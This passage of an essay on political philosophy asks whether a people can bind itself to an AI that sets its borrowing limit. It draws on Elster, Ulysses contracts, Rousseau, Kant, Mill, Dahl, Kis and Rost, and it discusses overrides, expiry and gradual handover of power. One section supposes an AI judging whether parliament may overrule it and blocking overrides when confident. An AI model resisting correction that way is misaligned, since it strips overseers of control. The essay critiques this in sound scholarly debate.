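Some constitutions allow a smaller majority to pass an amendment if it waits longer. Elster gives the example of Bulgaria, where three quarters of the members of parliament can amend the constitution in three votes on different days. If a proposal wins more than two thirds but less than three quarters, it can be reintroduced after two to five months, and two thirds are then enough. The republic could let two thirds raise the limit at once and a simple majority raise it after three months.

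The public override depends on members giving reasons specific enough for newspapers to check, such as "tax receipts have fallen by a fifth since March". Voters learn nothing from "exceptional circumstances". The override should also expire after a year, so that members who want to continue it must vote again. The right to send the AI's figure back for reconsideration would be too weak in a banking collapse, since the AI could repeat the same figure.

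Expiry changes who has to gather the votes. Opponents of the limit now need two thirds of two parliaments, but if it lapsed every five years, its supporters would have to find a majority each time to renew it. Constitutions that expire completely, as under Jefferson's 19-year rule, have rarely been put into practice, though some countries have planned regular reviews. Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution provided for a Council of Censors every seven years to propose amendments. Poland's 1791 constitution, which lasted only two years, called for a special assembly every 25 years.

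Lenders would dislike a limit that might end before their bonds fell due. The republic could reassure them by voting on each renewal five years early. A vote in year five would decide whether the limit continued after year ten, a vote in year ten would decide whether it continued after year 15, and so on, so lenders would always have at least five years' notice. Combined with a one-year override, this schedule would deal with both a sudden collapse and a lasting change of opinion. It would do less to prevent election spending sprees, so a second consecutive override might require a two-thirds majority.

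This leaves open whether an emergency is a reason to loosen the constraints or to tighten them. Elster notes that many constitutions forbid any amendment during a state of emergency. Their makers thought people could not be trusted to change the rules at such a time. Escape clauses are written for a different concern, that people may need to break the rules in an emergency, and both concerns could apply at once.

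### Which Ulysses to trust

Pelc often asks his graduate students which Ulysses the shipmates should trust. The crew in the *Odyssey* can answer because their orders contain no exceptions. But if the ship sprang a leak at the foot of the mast, where only Ulysses could see it, he would struggle and signal just as he does when he hears the Sirens, and the wax in his men's ears would keep them from hearing his warning.

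Putting a price on overrides seems to remove the need for anyone to certify that an emergency is real. The price deters members who are merely tempted to break the rule, because they know roughly what they would gain and it is less than the price, but it fails when members panic. Suppose an override is priced at 8 and obeying the rule during a shock would mean a loss of 1. Frightened members who overestimate that loss by 10 will pay the 8 to avoid it.

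Psychiatrists and lawyers have had to answer Pelc's question in practice. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a patient asks her doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. Someone with bipolar disorder may know that in a manic episode she will feel wonderful, reject all help and spend her savings.

The laws that allow such directives specify who determines that the later self has lost the capacity to decide. In Washington State, a patient can make her directive irrevocable for as long as she is incapacitated. Either a court or two clinicians, at least one of them a mental health specialist such as a psychiatrist, must find that she is. She can consent in advance to at most 14 days in hospital. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. The patient must be competent when she signs, and must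 describe the circumstances in which she wants compulsory treatment. When those circumstances arise, a psychiatrist who has not been treating her examines her, and a judge decides whether the treatment may go ahead.

Capacity also has a legal definition. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. A decision her doctors dislike, or even an unwise one, is not enough to show that she lacks capacity.

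Many patients want such directives. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who said they had bipolar disorder. 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, and 89 per cent of these supporters gave as their main reason that illness distorts their thinking. Of all respondents, 12 per cent were against, some because they considered their thinking during illness valid, and 7 per cent were ambivalent. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records the views of the self who does the binding.

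It is hard to see who could do the psychiatrist's job for a people. A doctor has seen many manic episodes and knows how they usually end, and the patient can say afterwards whether the doctor was right to hold her. A 55 per cent vote for more borrowing is not a symptom of illness. Anyone examining the voters would be one of them or a foreigner with his own interests. By the English standard, even a foolish vote would not prove that they lacked capacity.

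The question can be hard to answer even about a single politician. As Treasury secretary in 1862, Salmon Chase helped introduce the Civil War's paper money. In 1870, as chief justice, he wrote the Supreme Court's ruling that Congress could not make creditors accept it for earlier debts. The court reversed that ruling a year later. War may have clouded Chase's judgment in 1862, or he may have forgotten by 1870 what the war had required.

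### An AI that rules on the people's fitness

If an AI decided whether parliament was in a fit state to overrule it, it would be judging its own case. Someone might propose this arrangement because an AI does not panic. But it would be a problem even if the AI were also honest and had no wish to keep its power, because its main evidence about parliament's state would be that parliament disagreed with it.

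Suppose the AI initially puts the chance that parliament is panicking at 10 per cent. It thinks that a calm parliament would reject a correct figure one time in ten and a wrong figure eight times in ten, and that a panicking one would reject any figure nine times in ten. Parliament then rejects the AI's figure. The AI should now put the chance of panic at 43 per cent if it was 95 per cent sure that its figure was correct, but at only 18 per cent if it was 50 per cent sure.

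The more confident the AI is in its figure, the more likely it is to treat a vote against that figure as evidence of panic. It would therefore be especially likely to block an override when it was confident and wrong, which is when parliament would need the override most. A second AI from another supplier would not be judging a challenge to its own figure, but it might well share the mistake if its makers had trained it on similar data. It would also need a definition of political fitness, and the people who wrote that definition would have great influence over which overrides were allowed.

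If parliament alone could declare an emergency, it too would be judging its own case. Germany divides the task. A majority of the Bundestag's members can suspend the debt brake for an emergency beyond the state's control, but they must adopt a plan to repay the money. The constitutional court can then check whether the borrowing is connected to the emergency, without having to decide whether the members were calm when they voted.

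The republic could replace the question of fitness with questions about procedure, such as whether members voted twice, a week apart, to let a passing fright subside, and whether they published the evidence, the amount and the date on which the extra borrowing ends. A court can answer these without claiming to think more clearly than parliament. In a bank run, the first vote could take effect at once and lapse if the second failed. The AI could publish its objections before the second vote, which might persuade members.

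### When the earlier self is mistaken

In Homer, Ulysses' plan to have himself tied to the mast works because Circe has warned him about the Sirens and the ropes are strong enough. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found that people who bind themselves without such guidance do much worse.

She ran an experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people from low- and middle-income areas. Bank staff helped them plan how to save for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were then offered an account that made the plan binding. A client who fell three instalments behind would lose the account and pay a penalty to charity. Clients chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on how much they planned to save.

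Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the account opened it, and 55 per cent of these clients defaulted, typically losing about a day's wage. John doubts that bad luck explains the defaults, since most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan, whereas random misfortunes would have interrupted plans at every stage. The account had an escape clause for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and natural disasters, but nobody used it during the six-month study.

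Still, by the date each person had set for the goal, people who received the offer had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than a control group, whose members saved 27. But that average combines people who saved a lot with people who paid a penalty and saved almost nothing.

John's preferred explanation is that many clients knew they were impatient but underestimated how impatient they were. About 80 per cent chose the smallest penalty allowed. Someone who needs the threat of losing 400 pesos to keep saving, but thinks 150 is enough, loses the 150 and does not save. People whose answers suggested they understood their impatience were less likely to open the account and, if they did, less likely to default.

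Such failures are common. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that worked on the study, reports that in the other experiments John reviewed, often more than half of those who took on a commitment failed to follow through. In one exception from the review, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay if they missed a target. They met their targets 97 per cent of the time, but the penalty was large and they had set the targets cautiously.

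A people could make the savers' mistake by attaching too weak a penalty to an override. Suppose the founding voters expect the embarrassment of a recorded vote and a public explanation to restrain parliament, but in year three the members explain themselves without embarrassment and borrow as much as they like. The republic would have bought the AI and gone through the political fight, and lenders might trust it less than before it promised anything. The founders could also make the penalty so severe that parliament would not use the override even in a depression.

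Voters have little evidence for deciding how difficult an override should be, because nobody has yet seen how this parliament behaves under a limit. That is a strong argument for a first term of five years instead of 20. By then, voters would know how often parliament had overridden the AI, what reasons parliament had given and what interest lenders had charged, and could use that to decide again how difficult an override should be.

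## Whether a people bound to an AI still governs itself

Even with a five-year term and a workable override, the republic's citizens would live much of the time under borrowing limits that most of them might reject. Some philosophers would say that the citizens stopped governing themselves on the day of the founding vote, while others would say that keeping to the limits is part of governing themselves. The two sides disagree partly about how an AI would affect a people's control over its affairs, and partly about what self-government is.

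### What a people cannot promise

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the most sweeping objection in *The Social Contract* (1762). He calls the whole body of citizens, acting together to make law, the Sovereign. In the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, he argues that the Sovereign can pass its power to someone else but not its will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will", because Rousseau thinks it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. He concludes that a people that simply promises to obey acquires a master and "by that very act" dissolves itself.

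In "The Sovereign", a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that no fundamental law can bind the people, not even the social contract. A people that tries to bind itself is like a man who makes a contract with himself, which he can cancel whenever he likes.

These passages may leave room for some delegation to an AI. Rousseau says that a ruler's commands can pass for the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and stay silent. He might therefore accept an AI that set the limit each year, as long as a simple majority could overrule it on any day. He also lets a people make agreements with outsiders, as long as it doesn't give away part of itself or submit to another Sovereign. A promise to foreign lenders about next year's borrowing might meet that condition, but a promise to borrow whatever an AI decides for the next 20 years is much closer to willing today what someone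 else will want tomorrow.

The best reply to Rousseau is that a people is not much like a man who makes a contract with himself. The man can cancel his contract because nobody else has relied on it. When a majority lifts a limit on government borrowing, citizens who bought bonds because of the limit bear part of the cost, and many of them may have voted to keep it. That is some reason to keep the limit, but it does not settle how hard the limit should be to lift.

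Kant, in *An Answer to the Question* (1784), considers an assembly of clergy who swear to an unalterable creed to secure permanent guardianship over their members and, through them, the people. He calls such a contract void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it. He argues that one age may not put the next in a condition where it cannot extend its knowledge or correct its errors. He tests any law by asking, "Can a people impose such a law on itself?"

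Kant objects to a guardianship that nobody may question. He accepts a provisional order for a short, stated time if citizens remain free to criticise it in print, and he thinks a citizen must pay a tax even while arguing in public that it is unjust. By that standard, the republic's citizens could obey the AI's limit and criticise it in the newspapers. But 20 years is not a short time, and a model that nobody may replace would still be applying the economics of 2026 in the 2040s, which comes close to what Kant forbids.

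A defender of the limit could answer that it stops nobody from learning anything, and that large debts would constrain the next generation too. Kant's essay also leaves out whether the people have any part in ruling. He wrote it under Frederick II of Prussia, an absolute monarch, and praises him for letting his subjects argue as much as they like so long as they obey, which gives them no share in government. Kant's test can show that a people may not make a certain law, but a people could pass it every time and still not govern itself.

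In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explains why the law will not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that they find the result at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, so enforcing the sale would defeat the purpose of respecting his choices. His staying a slave also doesn't show that he finds slavery bearable, since he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

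A borrowing limit restricts freedom far less than slavery does, and the republic can leave the arrangement, though slowly. Mill says that life constantly requires us to accept such smaller limits. He also says that perhaps only engagements that concern money should be entirely irrevocable, an exception that seems to fit the republic's promise to its lenders. It hardly covers an agreement to let an AI write the whole budget, which involves money but would also settle how many teachers and soldiers the country has.

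Mill also insists that nobody should be free to do as he likes with other people's affairs "under the pretext" that they are his own. The 51 per cent who voted for the AI were also deciding the affairs of the other 49 per cent and of the children.

### Commitments that a people lives by

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld holds that a people can govern itself only over time, by making commitments, living under them and living up to them, and that no single vote can achieve this. He thinks debates about constitutions usually start from the mistaken assumption that a law is the people's own only if it expresses what they want now. On that assumption, any old constitution is hard to justify, and lawyers have to defend it by treating judges as spokesmen for the founders, for today's voters or for the people's deepest values.

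The idea is plausible for one person. A man who each morning did only what he felt like doing would not be running his life particularly well. If a people is similar, the majority that wants to borrow more in year six does not automatically speak for the people when it opposes an earlier commitment.

But this supports delegating decisions to an AI less than its defenders might hope. People live up to a commitment only if they could break it and choose not to. If a machine made a breach impossible, citizens would only be complying. They also need to keep working out what their commitment means as circumstances change, and the AI would take over that task if it decided what counts as "sustainable" debt. And a plan that won by two points may be one party's policy that the rest of the people never adopted.

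The constitutional theorist Bruce Ackerman would be stricter about that last point. As González-Ricoy describes his theory, a people makes higher law only in periods when citizens are deeply engaged, argue at length and reach a wide consensus, so a vote of 51 to 49 would not qualify. Higher law is then protected from ordinary politics, in which most citizens take little interest and their representatives trade favours.

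Samuel Freeman argued in 1990 that free and equal citizens could agree to entrench their basic rights and have judges protect them. He saw this as a shared precommitment, in which citizens use their equal political power to stop later majorities from taking that equality away. Waldron's objection from disagreement applies here too, since entrenchment favours whoever wrote the list of rights. A defender of Freeman could reply that having no list also favours whoever wins the next vote.

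Freeman's argument depends on what the citizens entrench. A borrowing limit is not a condition of equal citizenship, since people can be equals whether their country borrows 2 or 5 per cent of its income. The limit would come closer to being such a condition if excessive debt would eventually leave the state unable to pay for courts and elections, but its supporters would have to show that this danger is real.

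González-Ricoy's distinction between kinds of rules helps with the republic's law. He thinks Waldron's point about voting for a dictatorship holds only for rules about political power. An electoral law can be democratic because of its content even if a country adopted it undemocratically, as he thinks postwar Japan did. Rules on other subjects, such as privacy or the environment, are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them.

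The republic's law contains both kinds of rule. The cap on borrowing resembles an environmental rule, so a fair vote does much to make it democratic. Other clauses distribute political power by giving the AI authority and requiring two-thirds votes to remove it. The founding vote cannot make those clauses democratic, so whether they are depends on how much control they leave to the citizens.

### Delegating control and giving it away

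The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought that a people could let judges, officials or experts decide many matters and still be democratic, provided that it could effectively take back the power to decide any of them. If it could not, it had given control away rather than delegated it.

The republic can take its power back, but only slowly, through two-thirds votes in two successive parliaments. Dahl's word "effectively" also raises the question of whether the people would still know how to use it. After 15 years the finance ministry may have nobody who has ever set a borrowing limit, and members of parliament may never have debated one. In the 1980s Dahl feared that Americans had left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of specialists without ever voting to do so, and might not be able to take those decisions back.

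The republic could guard against this fairly easily. Each year, Parliament could debate its own non-binding figure and publish it next to the AI's. Members would stay in practice, and voters could see how often the two figures differed and which looked better afterwards.

Dahl also criticized guardianship, the claim that those who know best should rule, arguing that no group of people has ever shown the knowledge and virtue this would require. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that an AI might one day have that knowledge. The case against guardianship would then have to rest on something other than human failings.

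### Why equal treatment is not enough

Kis bases his own case on two conditions. The first, taken from Ronald Dworkin, is that citizens must "rule their officials, in the final analysis, rather than vice versa". The second is that a community's laws must treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, both when they take part in decisions and when the decisions affect their interests. In his view, a community that systematically mistreats some of its members has in effect split into two groups, one ruling the other, and to that extent does not govern itself.

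Kis rejects the view that equal treatment is enough without any control over officials, but he first sets out the argument for it. Suppose a woman votes "yes" in a referendum, and "yes" wins by 1,000 votes. The result would have been the same if she had voted "no" or stayed at home, and the same is true of every other voter. On this argument, no single citizen has any real control to lose, so it should not matter if representatives decide instead, as long as they treat everyone as equals.

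His example of a voting machine that occasionally reverses every ballot shows what is wrong with this argument. The machine favours nobody, and no voter loses the power to decide the result, since none had it alone. If equal treatment were enough, voters would have no complaint, but they are wronged because the result disregards what they meant. People therefore have a claim to influence the result together, even if none of them can determine it alone. Representatives who vote as they think best can also go against what their voters meant, so Kis requires control as well as equal treatment.

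The machine also helps with a puzzle from Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, which imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything ever digitised and rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Many philosophers value democracy because unequal power suggests that some citizens are wiser or worthier than others. But the algocrat is not a citizen, does not live among the people or enjoy the privileges of office, and leaves everyone equally powerless, so an argument from equality alone may not rule it out. Kis's conditions do rule it out, because its subjects would not rule anyone.

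Lechterman looks for the missing value in self-determination. People who had no part in making their laws may feel like strangers in the world those laws create, however well the laws serve them. He admits that it is unclear how much this should count, and that many people might give it up in return for much less injustice. In a 2021 survey by IE University, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. These answers do not show whether people would still favour the idea if they could not get the politicians back.

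The phrase "in the final analysis" in Kis's formula leaves unclear how long citizens may have to wait before they can overrule a decision. He tolerates long waits with judges, but they are harder to excuse when an AI sets the country's borrowing limit every year.

### Equal control

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. On this view, the subject of a kind master is still not free, and a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it.

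In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) apply this standard to AI systems that gather citizens' opinions and summarize what they collectively think. They welcome such summaries as a way for a people to understand itself but reject any binding use of them. They have in mind something like Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), which briefly interviews one voter and works out who should run the country.

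They doubt that there is an exact public will for a machine to discover. In one of their examples, seven voters rank three candidates. Four rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, b beats a by nine points to eight. A machine that announced the winner would have to pick a counting rule, and the voters' preferences do not determine which one.

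They argue that even a very good AI would leave citizens without equal control. In an ordinary vote, everyone can see that each person counts once, but nobody can check that a language model gave equal weight to every contribution. Citizens also need to be able to challenge a decision and get a reliable answer. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so the reasons it gives are poor evidence of what it will do next, and it cannot bear responsibility for being wrong. If people come to think of an AI as superintelligent, none of them will feel qualified to disagree with it.

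A supporter of the borrowing limit has a good answer to the objection about the public will. The republic's AI is not meant to determine what citizens want, and they would adopt it partly because it will sometimes refuse them. This doesn't answer the objection about control. A fixed formula answers that fairly well, since anyone can do the calculation. If the AI uses its own judgment, the law could at least name the officials who approve its instructions and make them answer for the results in parliament.

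The two-thirds rule also poses a problem for equal control, with or without an AI. Each member has one vote, but 34 members who want to keep the limit can block 66 who want to end it. In a 1952 paper that Kis cites when discussing his machine, Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule treats all voters alike but favours keeping the limit.

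Whether a two-thirds rule makes control unequal depends on whether the same people keep losing. A member who opposes the borrowing limit may still be grateful for the rule when it protects her religion. But if the rule nearly always protects bondholders and blocks what building workers want, bondholders have more control over the state, even though every vote counts once.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

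Rost argues that all these standards assume citizens' minds are roughly comparable to those of the people who govern them, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. In his view, citizens can't contest a decision or judge a record without it, but nobody had needed to state the assumption because it had always held. To see what happens when it fails, he imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over one limited field, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override the AI and must periodically renew its mandate, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

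He distinguishes opaque reasoning, which is hidden from people, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people cannot follow even when they can inspect every step. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, although its maker kept its workings secret. The court required written warnings and did not let the program determine a sentence. COMPAS was opaque, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the company had disclosed it. Better tools may make opaque reasoning visible, but they would not make incomprehensible reasoning easier to follow. An AI limited to reasons people can follow might lose the advantage they wanted from it.

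People might still judge such an AI by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can assess this from its record without understanding how it makes decisions. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but he thinks it weakens as the gap in ability between people and the AI grows. Suppose unemployment falls after the republic's AI tightens the borrowing limit. To know whether the tighter limit caused the fall, citizens need an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the best estimate might come from the AI.

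The usual safeguards might also fail together. A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to a parliamentary committee, and the government can eventually replace its governor. Each of these checks can make up for weaknesses in the others, but they all require someone outside the bank who can tell whether it is doing well. If nobody can tell whether an AI is doing well, parliament can still question or dismiss it, but will not know when it should.

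One objection is that Rost has rigged the test by applying standards designed for human governors to something that is by definition unlike a human. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while programs like COMPAS partly fail on legitimacy. These results show that the standards can be used to distinguish between familiar institutions, but not that they suit an unfamiliar one. Rost concedes that some of the failures may reveal limits in the theory.

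The republic can answer more practically that setting a borrowing limit does not require incomprehensible reasoning. If the law settles the trade-off between debt and unemployment, the AI only has to make forecasts, which people can score afterwards. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to fields where people can judge the results.

### The borrowing limit under each account

None of these writers discussed a law like the republic's, so the table gives what their positions seem to imply about each version of it.

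| Position | AI applies a formula | AI chooses each limit | AI writes the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau | Only if a majority can repeal it at any time | Only if a majority can overrule it at any time | No, it makes the AI a master |
| Kant | Yes, for a short term and open to criticism | Doubtful if nobody can replace the model | No, not for 20 years |
| Mill | Yes, as a promise about money | Probably, for the same reason | No, it settles far more than money |
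| Rubenfeld | Yes, if citizens keep it as their own | Only if citizens decide what it means | No, it leaves them nothing to live up to |
| Freeman | Only if debt threatens equal citizenship | The same | No |
| Dahl | Yes, if the people can take it back | Yes, if they also keep the skill to decide | No, control would be too hard to recover |
| Kis | Yes, if it decides better than yearly votes | Only if parliament can overrule a figure | No, citizens would not rule it |
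| Pettit | Depends on who keeps losing | Also needs reasons that people can contest | No |
| Rost | Yes, anyone can check it | Yes, while people can judge the results | No, if they cannot |

Almost every position allows some form of the formula, and none allows the AI to write the budget under the present law. The main disagreement is over whether an AI may choose each year's limit.

The doubts that Dahl, Rost and Kis raise are mostly about facts. If the AI's forecasts were the best available, it reported its work honestly, parliament kept the skill to take over, and the exits worked when people used them, Dahl and Rost would have few objections left, and Kis would ask only for a way to overrule a bad figure. A five-year trial would provide some evidence on these questions.

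Rousseau thinks that a people rules itself only while it can change its mind, whereas Rubenfeld thinks that it must sometimes hold itself to what it decided earlier. They disagree about what self-government means, and no discovery about AI could settle that. Nor could it settle the dispute between those who ask only that the laws treat people as equals and those who think people must also have a hand in making them.

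If Rousseau is right, citizens can never rely on a promise their state has made, while Rubenfeld's view makes it hard to say when an old commitment stops belonging to the people who live under it. Dahl and Kis avoid both problems because they let a people keep a promise for years and ask whether the people could still withdraw it. By their tests, the republic would still govern itself under an AI that chose each limit if parliament could set aside a figure in an emergency and the whole arrangement lapsed without a regular vote to renew it. The law the republic actually passed, with its 20 years and two-thirds votes, does not clearly meet that standard.

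### Binding a people never to hand over

A people might also use precommitment to stop itself from ever giving its decisions to an AI. In 1789 Jean-Joseph Mounier, a deputy in the French assembly, argued for a legislature with two chambers for a similar reason. As Elster reports, Mounier feared that a single assembly might increase a victorious king's power in a moment of enthusiasm, or in difficult times set up a dictatorship that would become perpetual. He wanted to keep a majority from giving its power away, whereas most constitutional restraints keep it from abusing that power.

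France had a single legislative chamber under its constitution of 1791. By 1940 it had two, and since 1884 its constitution had also forbidden any proposal to abolish the republican form of government. In July 1940, after Germany defeated France, each chamber voted almost unanimously to revise the constitution. The next day the two chambers met together and voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers to write a new one. Frightened legislators can pass a measure through two chambers as easily as one, so this kind of binding may well fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

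On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. For now the compact is a proposal to make a commitment. By Elster's definition, Britain would precommit itself only by setting up a constraint that doesn't depend on its own resolve, such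 as inspections that other countries could insist on.

A promise never to submit to an AI avoids some objections to a promise to obey one. Rousseau thinks a people cannot validly submit to a master, so it loses nothing by swearing not to, and he allows it to make commitments to other nations. Mill's refusal to enforce a slavery contract leaves the person free to decide everything else, now and in the future. Kis argues that countries which set up international human rights courts bind themselves jointly and share ownership of the courts' decisions. A compact on AI could work in the same way.

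These arguments apply only to a ban on handing over power permanently. A ban on every binding use of AI would also stop a later majority from trying out an AI's borrowing limit for a year, even if that majority could end the trial at any time. It could then complain of its predecessors as the majority in year six would complain of the borrowing limit. Seip's remark about binding others applies too, since the restraint would fall mostly on the many people who already like the idea of AI in government. Kant's objection would also count against a ban that nobody could revise, because a later generation might learn that an AI decides certain questions better and stays under control, but the ban would prevent it from acting on that knowledge.

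Still, a people that wrongly refuses an AI's help can change its mind next year because it keeps the power to decide, whereas one that wrongly hands over that power may be unable to get it back. This is a good reason to make handing over power harder than refusing to. The republic could let a simple majority adopt any arrangement that a simple majority can end, require larger majorities for arrangements that are harder to end, and forbid any that cannot be ended.

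Refusing to delegate to an AI can also do lasting damage. A country that would not let an AI direct its air defences might lose a war as a result. This danger is a reason to grant emergency powers that expire, but not to hand over control permanently.

A rule that humans must "keep control" would also need someone to interpret it. A court might have to decide whether a minister is in control if she has approved every recommendation an AI made for ten years. And a ban on any single large transfer of power would not prevent a series of small ones. Rost describes how legislatures that see an AI do well in one field might give it another, and then another, each time by a proper vote. If a parliament handed over 3 per cent of public spending every year, the AI would control 60 per cent of it after 20 years, though nobody had voted for that total. To prevent this, a people would have to limit the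 total, or let each grant of power lapse after a few years unless a majority voted to renew it.
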